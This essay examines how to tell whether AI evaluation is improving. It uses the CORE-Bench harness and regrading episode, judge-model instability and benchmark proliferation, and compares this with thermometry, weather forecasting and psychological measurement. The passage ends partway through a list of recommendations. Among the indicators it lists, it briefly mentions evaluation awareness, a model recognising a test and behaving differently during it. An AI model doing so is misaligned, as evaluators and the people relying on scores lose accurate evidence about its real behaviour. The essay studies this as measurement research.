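# How to tell whether the science of AI evaluation is making progress

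## What it would mean for AI evaluation to improve

AI evaluation measures what AI systems can do and how they tend to behave. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, buyers compare the scores, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) includes the purpose in its definition of evaluation, which is measuring and anticipating the behaviour of AI systems "to inform decisions about their use".

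Much of AI evaluation relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. The format dates to the late 1980s. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had funded years of AI research on grand promises and could not tell whether any of it was making progress, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). To measure progress, it settled on concrete problems, with public data for building systems and held-back data for testing them. It is harder to tell whether evaluation itself is improving, because evaluators have no held-back data for testing their benchmarks.

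### The parts of an evaluation

CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce scientific results. In its hardest version, according to the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*, the model receives the code behind a published paper and has to install its dependencies, run it, and answer questions about the results.

A language model only produces text, so other software, called the harness, has to pass it the task, carry out the commands it writes, collect its answer and score it. Many authors call the part of the harness that drives the model a scaffold. The harness also supplies the prompt, the instructions that the model reads first. Most evaluations also set a budget, a cap on time, money or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). On CORE-Bench, a program grades the answer by comparing it with the results that the benchmark's makers got when they ran the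 code themselves. When answers are open-ended, the grader is often a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers.

In late November 2025, the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs many models through the same tests, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench with the team's own harness, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming work, and it scored 78%. He also noticed that the grading program had marked some answers wrong over tiny rounding differences, and others because the model had read an ambiguous question in a different but valid way. The team checked the answers by hand, accepted those on eight tasks, and dropped a ninth task whose dataset was no longer online. These corrections raised the same model's score to 95%, and Kapoor (2025),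 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, declared the benchmark finished.

### The score as an observation

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes down what happened there in general form. Slightly simplified:

Y = h(θ; protocol, resources, judge) + error

Y is the score, and θ (theta) is the ability the test is meant to measure. The function h represents how a particular version of a benchmark turns ability into a score. Protocol covers the harness and the prompt, resources means the budget, and judge means whatever does the grading. Costa calls the equation an accounting identity. It lists everything that can change Y, and nobody fits it to data. Costa also allows θ to represent several abilities at once.

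The error is the variation that remains when everything else stays the same. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same team repeats the same measurement. Two runs of DeepSeek R1 on CORE-Bench with the same harness scored about 4% and 9%. Each of the two Opus 4.5 results comes from a single run, so nobody knows how large their error was.

"Construct" is another name for θ, the ability or tendency that a test is meant to measure. "The model scored 42% on CORE-Bench" reports an observation, while "the model is poor at reproducing research" is a statement about a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct.

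In that week Y rose by 53 points while θ did not change. The change of protocol accounts for 36 of those points and the change of grading for the other 17. Higher spending does not explain the gain, since the Claude Code run cost about $87 and the CORE-Agent runs cost more than $150. Anyone who followed only the top of the leaderboard saw the best score rise from 51% to 95% and could easily have mistaken the whole increase for a large advance in AI.

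The obvious remedy is to put every model through the same harness, which is what the Princeton team had done. The scores before regrading show why that was not enough:

| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.1 beats its successor by nine points with CORE-Agent but loses by 36 with Claude Code. The harness can therefore change how models rank, so its effect does not cancel out when they are compared. Kapoor was unsure why the ranking changed. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hampered stronger ones. If the tuning explanation is right, θ arguably describes the pair of model and harness rather than the model alone.

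Token budgets also affect scores on some benchmarks more than others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added about 12 points on average. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, showed a similar gain between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. The gains also depend on the feedback the harness provides. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tokens added 15 points when the model was told after each try whether it was right, and 8 when it was not.

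*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the answers fixed and swapped the judge models. No judge was best on all four datasets. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order.

### Three claims that people run together

"AI is improving" is a claim about the ability of AI systems (θ). "Evaluation practice is improving" is a claim about what evaluators do, such as repeating their runs, publishing the harness and the budget, and repairing faulty tasks. A third claim is that evaluation results are becoming better evidence, and this is the one that matters to anyone who has to act on a score. Results are better evidence when they support firmer conclusions about something outside the test.

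Progress in AI can make evaluation worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the leading models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in a single year, and warns that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. A benchmark saturates when scores get so close to its ceiling that it can no longer tell the best models apart. Stronger models also expose existing faults in benchmarks. When the best agents scored about 20% on CORE-Bench, hardly anyone could have noticed that the grading program rejected some correct answers, because few agents got far enough to produce them.

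Better practice does not guarantee better evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain why with the formula M(F) ∧ A → I, which means that the measurements M on a set of models F support an inference I only together with some assumptions A. One such inference is that AI agents can reproduce published research. The hand-checked 95% is a better measurement than the 78%, but CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code runs in under 45 minutes, and it tests for a few results from each paper. The inference therefore needs the assumption that agents do about as well on longer jobs and whole papers. More careful grading doesn't support that assumption, but trying agents on real papers at large scale would, and the Princeton team planned to do that next.

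### Why counts show little

AI evaluation is growing in volume. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that benchmark papers make up a growing share of a large sample of research, with faster growth since 2022. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) counted one category of language-model benchmark in 2016 and fourteen by 2024.

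More benchmarks make models easier to compare only if researchers use the same ones. In research on models for satellite and map data, they mostly do not, so new benchmarks have left the models about as hard to rank as before. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found 401 benchmarks in 152 papers. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025, and 35% of the papers used none of the ten most common.

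Safety testing has a similar problem. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and classed seven as popular; 137 had code repositories that their owners no longer maintained. Three of the benchmarks report a "safety score", but each defines it differently. In one it means that the model leaked no forbidden information, in another it averages safety for individual users, and in the third it weights medical harms. Solanke also found that the number of new safety benchmarks fell after a peak in 2023, and took this as a possible sign that the field was consolidating. That may well be right, but the number of new benchmarks is no use as an indicator of progress if a rise and a fall can both be good news.

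Counting measurements instead of tests does not solve this problem. In Costa's audit of the public record on leading AI systems, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from one programme, run by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. These results are useful, but they share tasks and methods, so a flaw in the method can affect all 52. Counts also don't measure quality. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found very few rigorous ones. The number of benchmarks is also easy to inflate now that language models can write them.

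A new evaluation institute is also an input. It brings staff and money and may improve measurements, but someone has to check whether it did. Counts are informative when they are very low, since a field with no test for a risk cannot measure that risk.

### Calls for a science of evaluation

Researchers have asked for something better for some years. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024), from an organisation that tests AI models for deception, compared the field to aviation in the early 20th century, when pioneers were still trying to get aircraft to fly reliably at all. It asked for a field that could say:

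- what exactly an evaluation measures
- how much of the range of possible inputs it covers
- whether the result holds in other conditions
- whether reruns agree
- whether the result supports a statistical guarantee, such as a failure rate below 1 in 10,000
- how well results on current systems predict future ones

The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter by evaluation researchers, welcomed the call but warned against ignoring the field's history and repeating work already done. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, pointed to the social sciences, where there is much to borrow because researchers have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly.

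Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, drew on drug testing, car safety and thermometry to call for measures that track performance in real use, repeated refinement of those measures, and institutions with the money and authority to run the tests. They held that a science has theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results and generalise beyond the laboratory, and methods that improve over time. They contrasted this with the habit of quickly building fixed benchmarks expected to be obsolete within months.

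### What an indicator needs

Both calls describe what a mature field would look like. Neither provides a number that researchers could compute each year to see whether evaluation is moving in that direction, and not every number would show this.

An indicator of progress needs a baseline. The 36-point gap between two harnesses on CORE-Bench can't show whether evaluation is improving until someone measures the same kind of gap on later models or works out how large a gap chance alone would produce.

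A measure of progress in AI evaluation must also be able to show decline. The number of benchmarks ever published can't do this because it only goes up. A better measure is the gap between a model's scores under two harnesses, which can widen.

Evidence about a test is more convincing when the test's makers don't control the outcome. They choose the tasks, the scoring rule and often the models, so they can make almost any test look good. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found that a newer model's benchmark gains did not show up in merged work. This finding carries weight because software projects decide for themselves which code to accept.

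Finally, an indicator should be hard to game, preferably harder than making an honest improvement. Agreement can be very easy to game. Yang and colleagues had one small judge model vote several times on each answer and took the majority. Its repeated votes nearly always shared the same mistakes, so accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Teams that share a harness, a task set and a judge could likewise agree because they share the same errors. Difficulty is also easy to game, because a broken question is very hard to answer. *BenchBench* (2026), a study of benchmarks written by language models, therefore counts difficulty as progress only where the questions are valid and distinguish between models.

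Seven indicators have enough of these properties to be worth computing, though none has all of them in full:

- Agreement between teams, or reproducibility, is how closely results match when different teams measure the same thing.
- The power to tell models apart is what a benchmark loses through saturation, which Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied systematically.
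- Comparability over time depends on linking, which means placing scores from two tests, or two versions of one test, on a common scale.
- New information, or incremental validity, is what a test adds to a prediction once the other available scores are known, and it can be small if a general factor, a single dimension, accounts for most of the shared variation in models' scores.
- Prediction of behaviour after release, or predictive validity, is the degree to which a score predicts a later outcome that someone measured separately, and it can suffer from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.
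- Agreement with incident records is the match between the failures that evaluators found or missed and the harms that people later reported.
- The accuracy of forecasts of test results is measurable as skill, which is how much better a forecast does than a simple reference forecast such as "no change".

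## How other fields showed that their measurements were improving

Other sciences have had to show that a measurement was getting better without a perfect measurement to compare it with. Nineteenth-century physicists did this for thermometers by comparing instruments with one another. Weather forecasters do this by checking every forecast against the weather that follows. Psychology is a cautionary example, because psychologists publish thousands of new measures a year and seldom reuse or check existing ones.

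### Thermometers

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers each used their own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". The quotation comes from *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, which traces how scientists learned to measure temperature.

The remedy was to mark the level of a thermometer's liquid at two fixed points, where water freezes and where it boils, and to divide the distance between them into equal degrees. But Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, describes how the best thermometers of the 1770s differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Air pressure explained part of the difference, but how the water was boiled seemed to matter too. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking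 a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Steam at standard pressure turned out to be a more reliable fixed point than boiling water.

Fixed points left a harder problem, because liquids do not expand evenly. When a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, an alcohol thermometer with the same fixed points reads 44°C and a water thermometer 26°C, according to the NYU notes. To find out which liquid is right, a physicist would have to plot each liquid's volume against the true temperature, which requires a thermometer that already works. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). Inferring a quantity X from an observable quantity Y requires a law, X = f(Y), but no one can test that law without knowing X some other way. AI evaluators have the same problem when they infer a model's ability θ from its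 score Y.

De Luc tried to get around the problem by calculating what a thermometer should read. A mixture of equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should be exactly halfway between the two temperatures, which was 40 on De Luc's scale, where water froze at 0 and boiled at 80. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he judged mercury the best. But the calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms, and later scientists disagreed about that. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixture was hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that it was colder, so the test could only persuade people who already shared De Luc's view of heat.

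In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault set himself an easier question. He left aside which thermometer showed the true temperature and checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he changed something that ought to make no difference. Chang's name for this property is comparability. For mercury thermometers, Regnault changed the glass:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
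|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

By 350°C the two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees. An air thermometer measures temperature by the pressure of the air enclosed in it. Regnault compared two of these, one filled with air about a quarter less dense than the other, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C. After that, he used only air thermometers above 100°C.

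This was persuasive because mercury thermometers had failed the same test, and because the test needed no theory of heat. Regnault had to assume only that a body has one temperature at a time, which Chang calls the principle of single value. Agreement still didn't prove that air thermometers were right, since they could all have been wrong in the same way. Regnault never showed that air expands in proportion to temperature. He was also lucky to get a clear answer, because several types of thermometer might each have passed the test while disagreeing with one another, leaving him no way to choose between them.

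Thermodynamic theory later provided better evidence. William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, used it to define a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, experiments by Thomson and James Joule then showed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with that scale in practice.

### Correcting a standard by using it

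Chang calls the general pattern epistemic iteration. Researchers start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to learn something, and then correct the standard.

In *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, an episode of The HPS Podcast, Chang starts the story of temperature with the human body. People first trusted a glass tube of liquid because the liquid rose when they felt warm. Then they noticed cases where the tube worked better than their own senses. Someone who holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in the same lukewarm bucket, feels cold in one hand and warmth in the other, but the tube gives a single reading. Scientists decided to trust the tube over their hands, even though they had first trusted it because it agreed with what people felt.

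The NYU notes describe a smaller example, in which an experimenter mixes two fluids and measures the temperature of the mixture. The measurement is slightly wrong if the vessel starts colder or warmer than the mixture, but the experimenter doesn't yet know the mixture's temperature. So the experimenter starts with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measures the mixture, sets the vessel to the measured temperature and repeats the experiment. The error shrinks each time because the vessel starts closer to the mixture's true temperature.

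Regnault also relied on an instrument that he had discredited, the mercury thermometer. He used one inside his air thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in its thin tubes, which held so little air that an error in that reading hardly affected the result.

It is hard to know when such a process is making progress. People can check whether a standard has become more precise, more consistent or applicable to more cases, and whether successive corrections are getting smaller. Nobody can check whether it is closer to the truth, so Chang argues that this can't be the criterion. Some lines of inquiry, such as Chang's example of alchemy, never stabilize, and researchers then have to start again from a different point.

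Agreement between instruments that work in different ways is especially good evidence, because such instruments are unlikely to share the same fault. In the nineteenth century Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple (which turns heat into an electric current) and alcohol thermometers. None of the three was beyond doubt, but their results converged around −40°C. The potter Josiah Wedgwood, who measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank, lost an argument to critics whose preferred methods agreed with one another. In Chang's account, that agreement was the main strength of those methods, each of which was as poorly established as Wedgwood's.

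### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting centres check their forecasts against the actual weather every day, for the whole globe, so they can test whether a change to their methods helped. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes this checking as a fundamental advantage over many other sciences.

The size of the errors is not enough to judge a forecaster by, because some weather is easy to predict. Forecasters therefore compare their errors with those of a simple reference forecast:

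skill = 1 − (forecast error / reference error)

One common reference is persistence, the forecast that tomorrow will be like today. Another is climatology, the long-run average for the time of year. Suppose that it was 14°C on Sunday, that the average for the week is 11°C, and that a forecaster predicts each temperature one day ahead:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
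| Actual temperature | 15 | 17 | 16 | 12 | |
| Forecaster | 15 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 1 |
| Persistence | 14 | 15 | 17 | 16 | 2 |
| Climatology | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 4 |

The forecaster's skill is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 against persistence and 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 against climatology. A perfect forecaster would score 1, and one who only matched the reference would score 0.

Whether a forecaster looks competent can depend on the choice of reference. Someone with an average error of 3 degrees would have a skill of 0.25 against climatology but −0.5 against persistence, because assuming that the weather will stay the same would give more accurate forecasts. Skill is also unstable over short periods, so forecasters need many days of results to measure it reliably. In a settled week, persistence might be off by only half a degree on average, and the good forecaster in the table, still off by one degree, would score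 −1.

The long record in Bauer and colleagues uses a related measure. Forecasters predict the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly five kilometres up. They subtract the usual height for the place and season from both the predicted and the actual height, then correlate the two differences. Someone who always predicts the usual height gets no credit, because their difference is always zero. Bauer and colleagues regard a correlation above 60% as useful and one above 80% as highly accurate.

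Between 1981 and 2013, weather forecasts for three to ten days ahead improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast became as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. This gain is easy to understand because people know what an extra day of warning is worth to them, whereas the value of an extra point on a benchmark isn't obvious.

Other accounts describe the same steady improvement. The Irish Times' *Talking about the weather* compares modern one-week forecasts with the three-day forecasts of 1980. The World Meteorological Organization's *Weather and Climate Forecasting* describes skill ten days ahead as "little more than a dream" when the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) opened in 1976. The centre achieved that skill in February 2010.

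Progress has continued since. ECMWF (2025) reported increasing skill above persistence in forecasts several weeks ahead, and clear improvements after an upgrade in November 2024. ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes one of the most significant gains in medium-range skill in recent years. In 2025 the centre also began regular forecasting with a machine-learning system, which works very differently from the older physics-based one. ECMWF scored the two side by side on temperature forecasts from August 2025 to February 2026. It could use the same test for both because any forecast can be compared with the observed weather.

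### Why people could believe the weather record

A measured improvement can have many causes, and in weather forecasting researchers can identify some of them. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere used to be much worse than those for the northern hemisphere. After 1999 the two converged, and Bauer and colleagues attribute this to better use of satellite data, which cover the whole globe.

Forecasters can also trace individual failures to their sources. A six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 misplaced a large atmospheric wave over Europe. Researchers followed the wave back to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast while keeping conditions in that region close to what had really happened, about half of the error over Europe disappeared. They learned from this where better observations would help.

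*Maturity of Operational Numerical Weather Prediction* argues that science advances faster when several centres share information and compete in a friendly way than when one centre works alone. The centres can compare themselves directly because the World Meteorological Organization maintains an inter-comparison of global forecast models. The paper also says that the public and the media hardly noticed the improvement in forecasts because it was so steady.

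Forecasters still face some of the circularity that thermometer makers faced. They cannot measure the atmosphere everywhere at once, so the "actual" height in the 500-hectopascal score is partly an estimate, which combines observations with a recent short-range forecast. The model being scored may therefore have contributed to the estimate it is scored against, and a fault that affects both its forecasts and the estimate could go unnoticed. The constant supply of new observations limits this problem. Forecasters also check some results directly against instruments, as ECMWF does when it compares its ozone estimates with readings from balloons.

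### Psychology's unused measures

Psychologists can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly. They have a method for dealing with this that resembles Regnault's, but they rarely use it. They take several procedures that are supposed to measure the same attribute and test whether the results are consistent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains.

Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes*, found that researchers use most psychological measures only once or twice. One database held 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire", 15 called "job satisfaction scale" and 11 called "self-efficacy scale". Psychologists call the mistake of assuming that measures with the same name measure the same thing the jingle fallacy. Readers could make the same mistake with the "safety scores" that Solanke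 found in AI benchmarks, because each has its own definition. The opposite mistake, the jangle fallacy, is to assume that two measures measure different things because their names differ.

Elson and colleagues also checked whether psychologists were settling on common measures. They used normalised Shannon entropy, which is near 0% when a few measures dominate and reaches 100% when researchers use all of them equally often. If a field had two depression scales and nine studies in ten used the first, the entropy would be 47%. Entropy should fall as a field converges on standards, but in psychology it stayed roughly level.

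*A Fragmented Field* (Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues, 2025), a larger analysis, reached a gloomier conclusion. In about 30 years of records, it found thousands of new constructs and measures every year, with fragmentation increasing over time. It does not independently confirm the earlier paper, because the earlier paper's four authors all worked on it too and both analyses rely on records from the American Psychological Association.

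Reusing a measure doesn't help much if everyone uses it differently. Flake and Fried (2020), in *Measurement Schmeasurement*, define questionable measurement practices as decisions that raise doubts about whether a measure is valid, and so about the study's conclusions. There are at least 280 scales for depression, and one of the best known, the Hamilton scale, has versions with 6, 17, 21, 24 and 29 questions. Even with a ten-question scale, a researcher can compute a total score in 1,023 ways by choosing which questions to include (2¹⁰ − 1). Psychologists have scored one laboratory task for measuring aggression in more than 150 ways across 130 publications.

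The choice of scales can change the findings. The correlation between loneliness and extraversion ranged from fairly strong (−0.44) to quite weak (−0.19) depending on which scales researchers used.

Many measures also have no evidence of validity. Flake and Fried report on a review of Many Labs 2, a large project in which many laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments. Of the 43 scales with multiple questions, 34 appeared to be ad hoc, meaning that researchers had made them up for the original studies and used them without such evidence. A later analysis, *Measurement reliability, construct validity, and transparent reporting*, found that both the Many Labs replications and the studies they repeated rarely reported evidence of validity, and that it was often inadequate when they did. Replication therefore doesn't prove that a measure is good, because dozens of teams can use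 the same questionnaire and get the same result without knowing what it measures.

### Is a large number of tests really a problem?

Some psychologists think that the alarm about the number of measures is overdone. In *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024) point out that a questionnaire may need different wording for a different age group or culture. Rival theories also need different tests. Researchers disagree about what psychopathy is, for example, so no single test could suit them all. Strict standardisation might also hide weak findings, because a finding that disappears after a small change to the questionnaire was probably never very robust.

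Psychology's best example is general mental ability. Psychologists have produced a great many tests of it, perhaps more than of anything else, and the results agree closely. That agreement is good evidence that the tests measure something in common, which a single test could not have shown.

The example shows that having many tests is harmless, and even useful, when people compare them, but it doesn't show that people usually do. Iliescu and colleagues expect poor measures to fall out of use as researchers switch to better ones. If that were happening quickly, use should be concentrating on fewer measures, and neither count showed this. But entropy across a whole literature would also stay high if psychologists kept moving into new subjects that need new measures, which would not be a failure.

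Thermometers multiplied too, but Regnault and Pouillet compared theirs side by side, so each new instrument could expose faults in the older ones. When psychiatrists worried that their diagnostic categories kept changing between editions of their manual, Chang similarly told them that change is fine so long as each revision builds on what came before. One could therefore judge a field by how many of its new tests come with a comparison against an existing test.

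Elson and colleagues want journals to require such comparisons. Under their proposed guidelines, anyone who introduces a new measure must show, with a separate group of people, that it is not redundant or that it adds to what existing measures predict. *Read my lips no new constructs*, an article about workplace psychology, goes further, calling for a moratorium on new constructs. This seems too broad, since it would stop good tests along with redundant ones.

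### What AI evaluators can borrow

Regnault's test is the easiest to copy. An evaluator can keep the model and the tasks the same, change something that should not matter, and see how far the scores move. Running two harnesses on CORE-Bench was an accidental test of this kind. The scores differed by 36 points, a much worse failure of comparability than any Regnault saw in mercury thermometers. Evaluators also have an advantage over Regnault because they can give many teams identical copies of a model, much as chemists send portions of one sample to many laboratories.

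However, the principle of single value is less secure in AI. If two thermometers in the same bath disagree, at least one is wrong, because the bath has one temperature. But if a model's ability depends on its harness, as the CORE-Bench results suggested it might, two different scores can both be right. So evaluators have to say what they expect to stay the same before they run Regnault's test. The choice of harness should not matter much to the general claim that a model can reproduce research, but it may well matter to a claim about a particular product.

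Some qualities may not fit on one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt that concepts such as poverty, or the quality of a PhD programme, have too many sides for a single number to capture without losing part of their meaning. Safety seems to be another such concept. If so, disagreement between safety benchmarks may be a reason to report several scores, and forcing the benchmarks to agree would make them less informative.

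The skill score also works for AI evaluation, since it needs only a forecast, an outcome and a reference. But AI evaluation lacks the long, continuous record that makes the score informative about weather. Weather forecasters have used the height of the 500-hectopascal level as a test for more than 40 years, and it will never become too easy. AI benchmarks saturate within months, so a record that covers several generations of models has to link different tests, as examination boards do when they equate this year's exam with last year's.

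A more basic difference is that the weather does not react to being measured, while people often do. Krause (2018), in *Possible Effects of Social Science Measuring and Measurements on Persons Measured*, warns that people who believe they are being measured may behave differently, which can distort both the result and any conclusions drawn from it about the rest of their lives. In AI evaluation, both developers and models can react. Developers know which benchmarks buyers look at and can train for them, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. A forecasting method that worked last year will probably work next year because the physics of the atmosphere has not changed, but an AI test that predicted behaviour well last year may already have lost some of its value, partly because it became known as a good test.

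Forecasters also have far more outcomes to learn from. A centre that issues one forecast a day can check about 3,650 of them in a decade for each place it covers. An AI company releases a few major models a year, and much of the evidence about how they behave after release stays inside the company. By the time there is enough evidence to judge a test, newer models have often replaced the ones it was used on. Psychologists who study hiring tests face a milder version of this delay, because they have to wait to see how the people hired perform.

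Evaluators can narrow the gap by predicting things that happen often, such as whether a software project accepts the code that an AI agent writes. This works less well for rare disasters. Weather forecasters have the same difficulty with extreme events, and Bauer and colleagues note that researchers are still developing scores for them because there are so few to check forecasts against. The record of forecasts improving by a day per decade comes from ordinary weather. A similar record for AI would be most informative about ordinary use and much less informative about the rare, severe failures that worry people most.

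## What reviews of published benchmarks have found

AI evaluators have no equivalent of the weather centres' daily record, so researchers have mostly judged benchmarks by reading the papers that introduce them. They check, for example, whether the makers defined what they were testing and estimated their margin of error. These reviews have found many weaknesses, but it is harder to tell from them whether benchmarks are getting better or how much the weaknesses matter.

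### Tests of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) is an influential early critique of benchmarks presented as measures of a general ability. Its title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has rooms for particular kinds of things, such as carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outdoors.

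Raji and colleagues argued that AI researchers had presented limited collections of tasks as tests of general abilities. Their examples included ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition, which one of its creators called an attempt to map the entire world of objects. They also included GLUE, a set of English-language tasks that its makers presented as a general test of language understanding. To measure general abilities, the makers should have chosen tasks systematically, guided by a theory of each ability, but they mostly used what was easy to get.

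The benchmark format had worked well for narrow jobs such as transcribing speech, because people could check whether the test resembled the job, which nobody can do for "language understanding". Raji and colleagues objected mainly to the claims that people based on such benchmarks, and did not deny that the benchmarks were useful. Their paper was a position paper with two case studies, so it could not show how common the problem was.

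### Scoring benchmarks against a checklist

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) turned complaints about benchmarks into a scoring system. They read the literature, interviewed more than 20 people who make or use benchmarks, and chose 46 criteria. A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise. They consider an average of 10 reasonably good.

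In one review of 24 benchmarks, at least two of its authors scored each benchmark independently and then agreed on a final score. The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation and 9.6 for maintenance, but only 6.2 for implementation, which covers things like working code. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy script for replicating their published results. Fourteen reported neither repeated runs nor any estimate of uncertainty.

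MMLU received the lowest score, 5.5. It is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and AI companies often quote their results on it. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, scored 11.0. Reuel and colleagues complained that companies report results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

The criteria all have equal weight, so comments in the code count as much as statistical significance. Reuel and colleagues admitted that benchmark makers could game their scores by meeting the easy criteria first, but thought that even a benchmark that did this would be better than one that met none. They did not assess construct validity, which they thought would take experts in each subject.

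### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues did ask about construct validity, and on a much larger scale. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, three covered from 2018 to 2024 and three from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. A language model then removed papers that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, leaving 522, and human reviewers cut these to 445. In a trial on 50 papers, the language model wrongly excluded one of the nine relevant ones, so the review probably missed some benchmarks.

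The 29 reviewers were experts in the field, and each read papers close to their own speciality. They filled in a codebook, a fixed list of questions about the phenomenon a benchmark is supposed to measure, the task, the metric, and the claims the benchmark's makers base on the results. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the right one.

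To see how far the answers depended on the reviewer, two people independently coded each of 46 papers. Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with a statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is the share of cases in which the two reviewers agree, and k is the number of possible answers, so κ is 0 if they agree only as often as they would by guessing at random and 1 if they always agree. The average κ was 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing in 76% of cases, so the percentages below are approximate.

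| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with results on similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The 16% is the most worrying figure, because most benchmarks exist to compare models, and without an estimate of uncertainty nobody can tell a real difference from luck. The 53.4% is less reassuring than it looks, because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured what users want.

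The third row shows that about a third of new tests come with a comparison against an existing test. This is a first value for the measure suggested by the history of thermometers.

Comparisons with real use are much rarer. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, but their detailed counts show that 119 papers qualified because the benchmark was realistic. Only 23 papers, about 5% of those reviewed, compared benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting, such as doctors' practices.

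The reviewers judged that the benchmark makers' claims matched the scope of their own definitions in 435 cases and went beyond it in only 18, which is better than Raji and colleagues might have expected. But about half of the definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness, and the makers cannot control what other people later claim.

Bean and colleagues ended with eight recommendations for benchmark makers:

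- Define the phenomenon precisely, and measure its parts separately if it has several.
- Keep other abilities from affecting the score. A model may reason well and still fail because it gets a required answer format wrong.
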